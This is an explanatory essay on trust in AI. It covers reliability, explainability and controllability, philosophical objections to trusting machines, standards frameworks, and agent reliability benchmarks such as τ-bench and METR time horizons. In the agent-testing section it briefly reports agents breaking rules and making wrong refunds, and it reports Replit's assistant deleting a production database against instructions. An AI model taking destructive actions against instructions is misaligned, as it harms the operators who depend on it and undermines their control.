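# Reliability, explainability and controllability as dimensions of trust in AI

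## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the attitude of someone willing to depend on an AI system when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake could do harm. Researchers who study AI together with the people and organisations around it often split trust into three questions: whether the system works dependably (reliability), whether people can understand the reasons for its outputs (explainability), and whether they can direct, correct or stop it in time (controllability). It is not entirely clear what these are dimensions of, because in everyday speech "trust" can mean an attitude, a quality of the trusted thing, or the act of depending on it.

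A nurse in a hospital emergency department enters a patient's age, complaint, pulse and blood pressure into a triage tool, which returns an urgency level that she can follow or overrule. If the tool rates a heart attack as indigestion and she follows it, the patient is left in the waiting room. She may also leave someone waiting by overruling a correct rating.

### An attitude, a property and a behaviour

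Most researchers borrow their definition of trust from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so the question of trust arises only when something is at stake. Trust is the willingness to take a risk, not the act of taking it. The paper also distinguishes trust from predictability, using the example of a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news and is therefore perfectly predictable, but whom nobody with bad news will trust.

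An earlier definition of trust between people applied only when one party perceives the other as acting with a will of its own. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) drops this condition. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Much later work on AI starts from this definition. The philosophical debate is largely about whether the condition can be dropped.

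Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of the people who run it, that justify trusting it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, which is what users believe about the system. Engineers can make a triage tool safe without being able to control what a nurse believes about it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output or leaving the task to it, whatever the user thinks of it.

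Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the others. Suppose the makers trained the tool only on adults and never said so. If the nurse follows it for a feverish two-year-old as confidently as for a man of fifty, she trusts a tool that does not deserve her trust. People make the same mistake about other people. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification, very likely with her patients' trust. The nurse may also distrust an excellent tool because the previous one was useless. She may trust the tool but not use it because the department is full and she does not have the two minutes it takes to enter the data. Or she may follow a tool she thinks is poor because the hospital demands a written justification for every override.

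Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to explain how trust and reliance can differ. In this model, beliefs about a tool shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to a behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour. Workload, lack of time and confidence in her own judgement also affect whether a nurse follows a tool's recommendations, so a hospital log in which nurses accept nine out of ten recommendations is evidence of reliance but is not enough to show trust. The difference also appears in experiments. In a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues describe, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about as much on advice from either.

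### How much trust, and in what

More trust is not always better. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do; overtrust exceeds its capabilities, and undertrust (which Lee and See call "distrust") falls short of them. Overtrust can lead to misuse. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust can lead to disuse. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

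Appropriate trust requires more than matching a tool's overall trustworthiness. A nurse's trust has poor *resolution* if it changes little when an update makes the tool much better or much worse. It can also lack *specificity* if she trusts the tool as much with small children, where it does not perform well, as with chest pain, where it does.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust in an AI system is always trust that the system will keep a particular *contract*, explicit or implied. The nurse might trust the triage tool to rank patients correctly, to treat patients of different races alike, or to keep their records private. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it, and it may well be able to keep one contract but not another.

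Even "being correct" covers several contracts. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. An explanation then reveals that the model does better on certain groups of cases than on others. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but a user can now trust it on the groups where it does better, because she can tell its likely successes from its likely failures.

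In a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half said they were willing to trust AI overall, but Everett and colleagues note that respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. On this view, researchers should ask people which AI they trust and what they trust it to do.

A nurse can distrust the tool on one contract, such as that it works for small children, while trusting it on others. Distrust in the sense of Jacovi and colleagues means that she believes the tool may fail her and therefore does not expose these patients to it, which is more than a lack of trust. If the tool really would fail with small children, her distrust is useful because it lets the department keep using the tool for everyone else.

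Jacovi and colleagues also call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does. The nurse's trust in the triage tool is unwarranted if it comes from the polished look of the screens. Good screens and good predictions often go together, since a vendor with a large budget may produce both, but the screens do not make the predictions good. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Their test for warranted trust is to measure a user's trust, change how trustworthy the system is (by handicapping it or swapping in a flawless one), and measure again. The size of the shift shows how much of the trust was warranted.

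Calibrated trust and warranted trust are different, though people often treat them as the same. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a tool is, and warranted when the tool's reliability is what causes it. A nurse who trusts an excellent triage tool because she loves its screens has about the right level of trust, but her reason for trusting it won't protect her if an update makes it worse. One way to test for warrant is to see whether trust falls when the tool gets worse, but this test can mislead. If nurses never learn what happened to the patients they sent to the waiting room, their trust will not change, even if they based it on an honest reading of an earlier trial. Unchanged trust may therefore reflect missing feedback as much as gullibility.

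### Whether anyone can trust a machine

So far "trusting the tool" has passed as ordinary English. A number of philosophers think it is a mistake. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that worked on the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the guiding idea of those guidelines "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, who disagree with him, set out the reasoning on his side in numbered premises. With the usual definition of trust put first, it runs:

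1. To trust someone is to rely on them and, in addition, to count on an extra factor, such as their goodwill, their commitment or their moral obligation towards us.
2. AI systems have no goodwill, make no commitments and bear no obligations.
3. Therefore people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

The case for treating trust as more than reliance rests on how people react to failure. People are disappointed when a lamp does not light, but a friend who gives away their secret has betrayed them and owes them an explanation or an apology. Reliance alone does not seem to explain the difference. Durán and Pozzi give another example, a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95%. However reliable the network is, it would be monstrous for a judge to sentence people based on its output. There is less agreement about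 what trust adds to reliance. Karen Jones describes an expectation that the other person will be moved by the thought that we are counting on them, while Katherine Hawley centres her account on commitment. Joshua Hatherley says that we rely on people when we predict what they will do and trust them when we judge that they ought to do it.

Zanotti and colleagues grant the second premise for existing systems and treat machines with intentions and free will as conjecture. The premise is certainly safe to assume for a triage score. If the conclusion follows, the question of whether the triage tool deserves trust would not apply. The tool would not be untrustworthy either, because only something that could have had goodwill can be blamed for lacking it.

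Some critics also argue that describing AI as trustworthy is harmful. Joanna Bryson warns that companies that present their software as a trustworthy agent can shift the blame onto it when something goes wrong.

Defenders of trust in AI have disputed different parts of the argument. Georg Starke and colleagues dispute the second premise and credit AI systems with a minimal kind of agency. Their model is a Berlin door key that its user cannot pull out of the lock without locking the door, so the key's design helps enforce the rules of the house. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency is enough for responsibility, and it is hard to disagree, since we do not hold a key responsible for what it does.

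Andrea Ferrario and colleagues reject the first premise. On their account, the nurse merely relies on the tool while she is still checking it, and trusts it once she depends on it without checking. This kind of trust does not involve goodwill. But people also rely on stairs and light switches without checking them, and Durán and Pozzi ask why giving up monitoring should turn reliance into something else. The account identifies a real and important change in the nurse's behaviour, but it is unclear whether that change should be called trust.

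Other writers keep the extra factor and locate it in people. Philip Nickel holds that clinicians who let a tool answer a question for them hand over some of their discretion and expect the tool to work as it should. Its makers are obliged to meet that expectation. Margit Sutrop goes further and argues that to talk about trust in AI is to talk about trust in the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) describes a "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier.

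This seems the best answer to the puzzle about betrayal. If the triage tool fails a child because the vendor hid that it had never trained the tool on children, the nurse has every right to feel betrayed by the vendor. Durán and Pozzi object that systems which learn can behave in ways their developers did not foresee. That is true, but people trust a vendor to test the tool, monitor its performance and admit when it fails, not to foresee every output.

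The answer leaves out the nurse's attitude to the tool itself, which differs between patients with chest pain and toddlers even though the vendor is the same. She might also dislike the company and still depend on its product because she has confidence in the regulations that bind it, a combination Duenser and Douglas expressly allow for. Jacovi and colleagues accordingly distinguish trust in the tool from trust in the developer, which they class as trust between people by proxy.

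Zanotti and colleagues propose giving up the search for a single notion of trust. They argue that trust between people and trust in AI are distinct but share a core. In both, the trusted party must be reliable, reliability is not enough, and the one who trusts is vulnerable. Trust in AI also requires ethically loaded features of design and use, such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Their main example is software that detects skin cancer as well as doctors do in tests, although some such programs do markedly worse on dark skin. This example is only half convincing as an argument that trust requires more than reliability, because a program that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for those patients. The face-sorting network is a better example, because raising its accuracy would not make it fit for use in a courtroom.

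Everett and colleagues point out that even if trust in AI is a conceptual mistake, people may still make it, and psychologists can study how they do so. In one experiment, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This means that the nurse probably has an attitude of trust towards the AI, and that it can influence which patient she sees next, though the experiment doesn't show whether that attitude is fitting.

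### What the dispute means for a three-part account

Reliability, explainability and controllability are mostly properties of the system. If the sceptics are right, a triage tool with all three would be excellent to rely on, but that reliance would not amount to trust. Zanotti and colleagues could count the three towards trustworthiness but would find the list incomplete, most obviously because it omits fairness. For Sutrop, the list describes the product and leaves out whoever is answerable for it. On any of these readings, the three are at most *grounds* for the nurse's attitude, not parts of it, even though they appear under the heading of trust.

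Of the three dimensions, controllability is the hardest to treat as a dimension of trust. Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. A nurse who can freely overrule the tool, and who would notice when she ought to, is hardly vulnerable to it and has little need to trust it. Duenser and Douglas report a similar argument that asking for more transparency is asking for more control, which lowers the risk and with it the need for trust. Control may therefore sometimes be a substitute for trust, although one would expect it to be a reason for trust.

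The dispute also affects what researchers should study. A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and routines through which it operates. The triage tool is part of a system that includes the nurse, the rule about written justifications, whoever reads the error reports, and the vendor that issues the updates. Two hospitals could run identical software and deserve different amounts of trust because only one of them follows up on its mistakes. Duenser and Douglas hold that the people who design, deploy and use an AI system matter as much to its trustworthiness as the technology does. They found that, of 172 papers on responsible AI that discussed trust, 108 did so in connection with transparency and explainability, compared with 23 for accountability and 23 for reliability and safety.

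To study these concepts empirically, researchers have to operationalise them, that is, turn them into something they can observe and measure. They could ask the nurse how far she agrees with "I can trust the system", count the recommendations she follows, or record how far she shifts her own ranking after seeing the tool's. The first measures her attitude and the others measure her behaviour, and attitude and behaviour can diverge for all the reasons above. Everett and colleagues note that many questionnaires mix items about trust with items about the system's qualities, such as "The system is reliable", so a high score may reflect the nurse's opinion of the tool more than her willingness to depend on it. The stakes also matter, since a volunteer who ranks invented patients at home puts no real patient at risk by following the tool. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an experiment which only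 asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

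## Where the three dimensions come from

Writers on AI often group reliability, explainability and controllability together, usually alongside a few other terms and usually without explaining the choice. No founding paper seems to exist for this exact set of three. There also seems to be no validated model, meaning one tested to show that people's survey answers fall into these three groups and that the groups predict trust.

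The earliest text to name all three dimensions together may be a set of governance principles that a national expert committee in China issued in June 2019. Under these principles, AI systems should "continuously improve transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability" (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2019). The committee put this under the heading of safe and controllable AI, and wrote that systems should gradually achieve auditability, traceability and trustworthiness. It was setting goals for developers and offered no theory of why people trust machines.

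Later research on users repeats the grouping, but the full list of factors varies. *Persuading Patients Using Rhetoric to Improve Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, an experimental study from 2023, mentions all three in one passage on trust, together with education, past experience, model complexity and bias. Fischer and Schellenbach (2026), in *Analyzing Trust in AI*, add usability to the three and write that earlier studies have shown that these factors affect how people perceive AI. One of the two works they cite for this is the paper by Jacovi and colleagues, which is a conceptual argument, not an experiment. Fischer and Schellenbach's own model has ten technical and social factors. It includes reliability twice, places explainability under comprehensibility, and leaves out controllability.

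Some researchers use only two of the three dimensions. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 179 students on online degree programmes how much they would value six explainability features and six controllability features in a recommender system. Drzyzga derived the features from places where AI conflicts with ordinary rules of interface design. Students cared most about learning which criteria had led to a result, which had a median rating of 5 on a five-point scale. Ten features had a median of 4, including the option to restore the original settings. A result that matched the student's self-assessment had the lowest median, 3. Students evidently want both kinds of feature, but the survey did not measure whether either kind would make them trust a system more.

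### Roots in research on automation

The older of the triad's two sources is psychological research on couples. *What is trust, actually?* (Ala-Luopa, 2022) draws on John Rempel and colleagues, who in 1985 described three bases of trust between romantic partners. Early on, people trust a partner because they can anticipate what the partner will do (predictability). Later they trust because the partner has behaved consistently (dependability), and finally because they judge that they can rely on the partner in general (faith).

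In 1987, Bonnie Muir applied the same three terms to people who operate automated machines. On her account, the nurse would first learn what the triage tool tends to do with a given set of symptoms, then notice that it keeps doing so, and only later come to rely on it in general. Muir and Neville Moray reported in 1996 that the order can also be reversed, with faith coming first. This is plausible for a tool the hospital has approved. On the first day the nurse has no record to go by, so if she relies on the tool, she does so on faith.

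John Lee and Moray proposed a different set in 1992, which Lee and See later adopted: *performance*, *process* and *purpose*. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, and includes its reliability. Process is how the automation works, in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation and the operator's goals. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. In the emergency department, performance is how often the tool's urgency levels have been right. Process is whether its way of ranking patients suits the patient in front of the nurse. Purpose would become an issue if the hospital used the urgency levels to decide how many nurses to employ.

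Reliability comes directly from this work. Explainability is less directly connected, because an explanation is a way for the nurse to learn about the tool's process, not a part of that process. A good explanation may show her that the process is bad. A closer precedent for explainability is Shoshana Zuboff's field study of workers adapting to computerised manufacturing, published in 1988. The workers' trust began with trial and error, continued with an understanding of how the technology operated, and ended in faith.

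Neither Muir nor Lee and Moray had a dimension for control. My best explanation is that they took it for granted.

They wanted to know when operators would leave a machine running and when they would take over, a question that arises only if the operators can take over.

### Roots in standards

Controllability entered the discussion of trust mainly through standards and policy. In May 2020 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published technical report TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence*. Its scope includes "approaches to establish trust in AI systems through transparency, explainability, controllability, etc." The scope lists reliability separately, among the properties that engineers should assess and achieve, along with availability, resiliency, accuracy, safety, security and privacy.

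So the scope treats explainability and controllability as ways to build trust, and reliability as a quality to test. The rest of the document does not follow this division. Its chapter on mitigation measures covers all three, along with privacy, bias and hardware faults. Its examples of the characteristics of trustworthiness include reliability, transparency and accountability, but not explainability or controllability.

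ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", and trust as the confidence of a user or other stakeholder that a system will behave as intended. Unlike Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, this one does not require the trusting party to be vulnerable. The document also sets no levels of trustworthiness, so a hospital cannot use it to decide how reliable a triage tool has to be. One passage suggests why explanation became so prominent. People without technical training may come to trust a system through a "subjective pedagogical explanation" of its behaviour rather than through objective verification of its performance. If that is right, a vendor could win trust in a poor tool by explaining it well.

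The 2020 report used the words "explainability" and "controllability" without defining them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, published in 2022, filled the gap. Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for an ISO/IEC group, puts the definitions side by side:

- Reliability is consistent intended behaviour and results.
- Explainability is a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand.
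- Controllability is the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in the system's functioning.

The 2022 standard groups reliability, explainability and controllability with robustness, resilience, fairness and transparency rather than treating them as a separate set. A later specification, TS 8200, covers controllability on its own.

### The triad and its rivals

Mayer and colleagues held that people judge one another's *ability*, *benevolence* and *integrity*. Ability is competence in the matter at hand, benevolence is how closely the other party's motives match one's own, and integrity is keeping to principles one finds acceptable. Researchers first applied this list to technology unchanged. Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues recount that this drew the familiar objection that machines have no will or moral agency.

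In 2011 Harrison McKnight and colleagues proposed *functionality*, *reliability* and *helpfulness* as dimensions of trust in technology. Functionality means having the features a task needs, and helpfulness means giving adequate and responsive help. Sources differ on which dimension of trust in people corresponds to reliability. *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022) pairs it with integrity, since both involve consistency, whereas ISO/IEC's 2020 report puts it under ability. The 2022 paper also argues that McKnight's model does not fit AI perfectly, because AI is more than a technology, and measures "human-like trust" separately from trust in functionality.

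Two official lists are longer. The European Commission's expert group set out seven requirements in its 2019 guidelines, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which the online guide *Trustworthiness* reproduces. The table shows roughly where the three dimensions fit into each list.

| Model | Closest to reliability | Closest to explainability | Closest to controllability | What the triad lacks |
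|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues: ability, benevolence, integrity | Ability, and the consistency in integrity | None | None | Good intentions, moral principles |
| McKnight and colleagues: functionality, reliability, helpfulness | Reliability | None, though help may include explanations | None | The right features for the task, responsive help |
| Lee and Moray: performance, process, purpose | Performance | Process, in part | None | The designers' intentions |
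| EU expert group: seven requirements | Technical robustness and safety | Transparency | Human agency and oversight | Privacy, fairness, social and environmental well-being, accountability |
| NIST: seven characteristics | Validity and reliability | Explainability and interpretability | No separate item | Safety, security, privacy, fairness, accountability |

The triad adds control to what the three psychological models cover. This is useful because a nurse who can overrule a tool is in a different position from one who cannot, however competent the tool is. The EU list already includes control, since it begins with human agency and oversight. The EU and NIST lists also cover matters that the triad omits, such as privacy and accountability. A vendor could sell patients' records without making its triage tool any less reliable, explainable or controllable, and a tool can have all three properties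 even if nobody has agreed to answer for its mistakes.

The lists also differ in what they describe. Ability, benevolence and integrity are qualities that someone perceives in the party they might trust, while the EU and NIST lists describe what developers should build. The triad's terms come largely from engineering, but researchers often use them for users' impressions. When a paper reports that "reliability" raises trust, the word may mean a lower error rate or only a belief that errors are rare. Questionnaires built on these models are ambiguous in the same way.

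None of the five models includes much about the person doing the trusting. Ala-Luopa writes that Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed experiments on automation in 2015 and found that trust also varies with a person's age, culture and personality, and with workload and risk. Two nurses could agree about all three properties of the triage tool and still trust it to different degrees.

### How often researchers use the terms

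*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from two AI ethics conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). It found 235 full papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness", and kept the 43 that defined, measured or seriously discussed it. It then recorded which dimensions from an ISO list of trustworthiness terms each paper mentioned. Transparency was mentioned most often, in 21 papers. Explainability and accountability each appeared in 12, controllability in 5, and reliability in 3.

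This community does not usually divide the subject into reliability, explainability and controllability. Only three of the 43 papers mention reliability, so at most three can include the whole triad. Attention is also uneven, since seven times as many papers mention transparency as reliability.

These paper counts don't show that explainability matters four times as much to trust as reliability does. Researchers write about what is fashionable, unsolved or likely to be accepted by a particular conference, and one of the two conferences searched has "transparency" and "accountability" in its name. Engineers who study how to stop a runaway system may publish elsewhere and never use the word "trustworthiness", so the search may have missed their work.

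The low figure for reliability, three papers in 43, is especially hard to interpret because Mehrotra and colleagues criticise the field for concentrating on technical attributes "such as reliability, robustness, and fairness". Vocabulary probably explains part of the discrepancy. "Accuracy" and "quality" occur often in the same papers, and an author who reports a model's error rate is writing about something close to reliability. A count of terms also doesn't show whether researchers tested any effect on trust.

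### A reliable, explainable and controllable system that works against its user

Suppose a health insurer gives its members an app that advises them whether a symptom needs a doctor. Visits cost the insurer money, so it has set the threshold to keep borderline cases at home. A woman with a tight chest would be wrong to trust the app with this decision, even though it is reliable, explainable and controllable. It is reliable because the same symptoms always get the same advice, which is the advice the insurer intended. It is explainable because it truthfully tells her that her age and normal pulse counted most. It is controllable because she can correct her answers, ignore the advice or delete the app, and the insurer can change the threshold at any time.

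A defender of the triad could propose stricter tests that the app would fail, but each would rely on an idea that the three words do not contain, namely that the system should serve the person who depends on it. Reliability could mean doing what the user, not the owner, intends. A full explanation would mention the threshold and the reason for it, and real control would let the member move the threshold herself. These demands are sensible, and an app that met them would be much better.

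Other models do cover the question of whose side the app is on. Mayer and colleagues would treat it as a matter of benevolence, and Lee and Moray as a matter of purpose. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a triad of dependability, controllability and "alignability" (values, goals and intentions), and moves explainability down to a longer list of technical factors. McKnight and colleagues replaced benevolence with helpfulness, and a member may well find the app helpful because its help is prompt and responsive. The change avoided attributing motives to a machine, but it also dropped the question of whose side the machine is on, which still applies even if machines have no motives, because the insurer does.

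Transparency would help more than explainability. ISO/IEC's 2022 standard includes design goals and design choices in the information a transparent system may make available, and a member who knew the insurer's goal could discount the advice. But the insurer would have to publish that goal, and Mehrotra and colleagues point out that companies have a strong commercial reason not to advertise facts that would lower trust in their products. In a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Duenser and Douglas therefore say that trust in AI includes trust that developers will not exploit people's confidence in them.

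People can therefore reasonably distrust the app even if it scores well on all three dimensions. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that people who have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion may rationally distrust AI systems that formally comply with ethical principles. If an insurer has wrongly refused a member's claims before, she has good reason to see a doctor about her chest, whatever the app advises.

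## Reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended, under stated conditions, over time. A triage tool that sends every patient to the waiting room is consistent but not reliable, because it is meant to identify urgent cases. If a tool has been tested only on adults, a good record does not show that it is reliable for toddlers. One good week is also not enough to establish reliability, because the patients, staff and software may change.

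Accuracy is the share of cases the tool gets right. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correctness from reliability and robustness. It describes reliability as delivering acceptable results consistently over time, and robustness as correct behaviour under invalid inputs or stress. A robust triage tool gives a sensible urgency level even when the nurse leaves the blood pressure blank or types "can't catch her breath" instead of "short of breath".

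Safety, in the narrow engineering sense, concerns how much harm a system's failures do. In triage, for example, rating a heart attack too low can kill a patient, which is worse than wasting a bed by rating a sprained ankle too high. A system has calibrated confidence when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the ratings it marks as 80% certain are correct. This is a property of the system, unlike calibrated trust, which belongs to the user.

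Writers disagree about how much the term "reliability" covers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses it to include consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, a division drawn from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing. Article 15 of the EU AI Act names accuracy and robustness separately and requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in both. The narrow sense, consistency alone, is more useful for thinking about trust, because a nurse may have good reason to trust a tool's consistency but none to trust how it handles unusual inputs.

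### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems each attempt the same ten tasks five times. System A solves the same eight tasks on every run and fails the other two. System B has a probability of 0.8 of solving any given task on each run. Both average 80% accuracy, but the probability that B solves a given task on all five runs is only 0.8^5, or about 0.33.

| Over five runs | System A | System B |
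|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks right on every run | 80% | about 33% |
| Tasks right on at least one run | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Tasks right on most runs | 80% | about 94% |

Researchers call the "every run" score pass^k and the "at least one run" score pass@k, where k is the number of runs. A vendor who reports only pass@k could make System B look almost perfect.

System A is easier to work with. Once its users know which two tasks it fails, they can do those two themselves, whereas B could fail on any task. But if B's runs really are independent, its users can run it five times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 94% of the time, while repeating A changes nothing. Repetition only works if a run does no damage. A triage tool can rate the same patient five times before anyone acts on the ratings, but software that issues refunds could pay the wrong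 customer on the first run.

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and any failure ruins the task, it succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To finish 99% of such tasks, a system would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time. Real steps are seldom independent. A system does better than this if it notices and repairs its mistakes, but building on a mistake can do more damage than a single failed step suggests.

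### Testing AI agents

The arithmetic matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. The usual test of an agent is its average success rate on a fixed set of tasks, which would not distinguish System A from System B. Rabanser and colleagues therefore built twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They took the tasks from two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and τ-bench simulates a customer service desk where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds.

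The researchers ran every task five times to measure consistency. To test robustness, they reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%. Once an agent had finished, they asked it how confident it was. A separate language model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity, and how serious each breach was.

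The score for consistency of outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. System A therefore scores 1, whereas System B scores 0.36 in the long run. Because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, the score means little unless it is read alongside accuracy.

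Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of reaching an answer.

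In robustness tests, most models coped well when their tools failed. Oddly, many still did worse when someone reworded the instruction without changing its meaning.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved on GAIA and has worsened in some of the newest models tested. Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

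The newest models also broke fewer rules, and most breaches were mild. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. It recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result. For example, an agent could book the right flight but also email the customer's passport number to a stranger.

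Tests of reliability can themselves be unreliable. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents' calibration looked much better on these, because an agent that is confidently right seems overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Rankings of agents can also change with the sample of tasks or the judge, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. The evidence from Rabanser and colleagues is limited to two benchmarks with one setup for each, and stronger models have come out since.

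Greater accuracy must eventually make an agent's outcomes more consistent, but it does not necessarily make the remaining failures less severe. Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics independent of accuracy, which is only partly true for consistency of outcomes. An agent with an average success rate of 80% can score as low as 0.36 for consistency, as System B does. At 99%, it cannot score below about 0.96, because it fails too rarely for its outcomes to vary much. Yet a single severe failure can outweigh a thousand successful runs, for example if an agent deletes a company's production database against instructions, as Replit's AI assistant did.

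How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it works alone.

### Task length and the 50% point

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the time a person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, takes over a hundred software tasks, times skilled people on most of them, runs each model several times on every task, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The same paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the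 horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models were still improving rapidly and that their abilities were getting harder to measure.

This is remarkable progress, but a time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete and is a poor guide to its dependability. A model given a task as long as its 50% horizon has an even chance of completing it. That is very useful when the result is easy to check, but much less so when someone has to rely on it unchecked.

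A reader also cannot tell from a 50% rate whether the model resembles System A or System B. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. A user who needed the right answer every time could therefore depend on it for only about a third of these tasks, and even with unlimited retries it would have solved only about two thirds.

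The time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is above 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes when METR first measured it, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR has since added tasks and corrected a fitting error, so these figures will have changed.

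METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. As a rough illustration, if the curve through the two points for Opus 4.5 stays logistic in the logarithm of task length, it reaches 99% at about seven seconds. That number should not be taken literally, since it is extrapolated far beyond the two points, but it shows how little a horizon of nearly five hours guarantees.

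METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was almost eleven times as long as its 80% horizon, a gap of about three and a half doublings. If both horizons double every seven months, models would reach today's 50% horizon at an 80% success rate in about two years, or sooner if growth has sped up.

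*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This can be consistent with the finding that reliability has hardly improved, because small gains per step produce large gains in the length of task an agent can complete. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 independent steps. At 99.5%, the figure doubles to about 138. An agent can therefore handle longer tasks than last year's agents while still giving different results when it repeats the same task.

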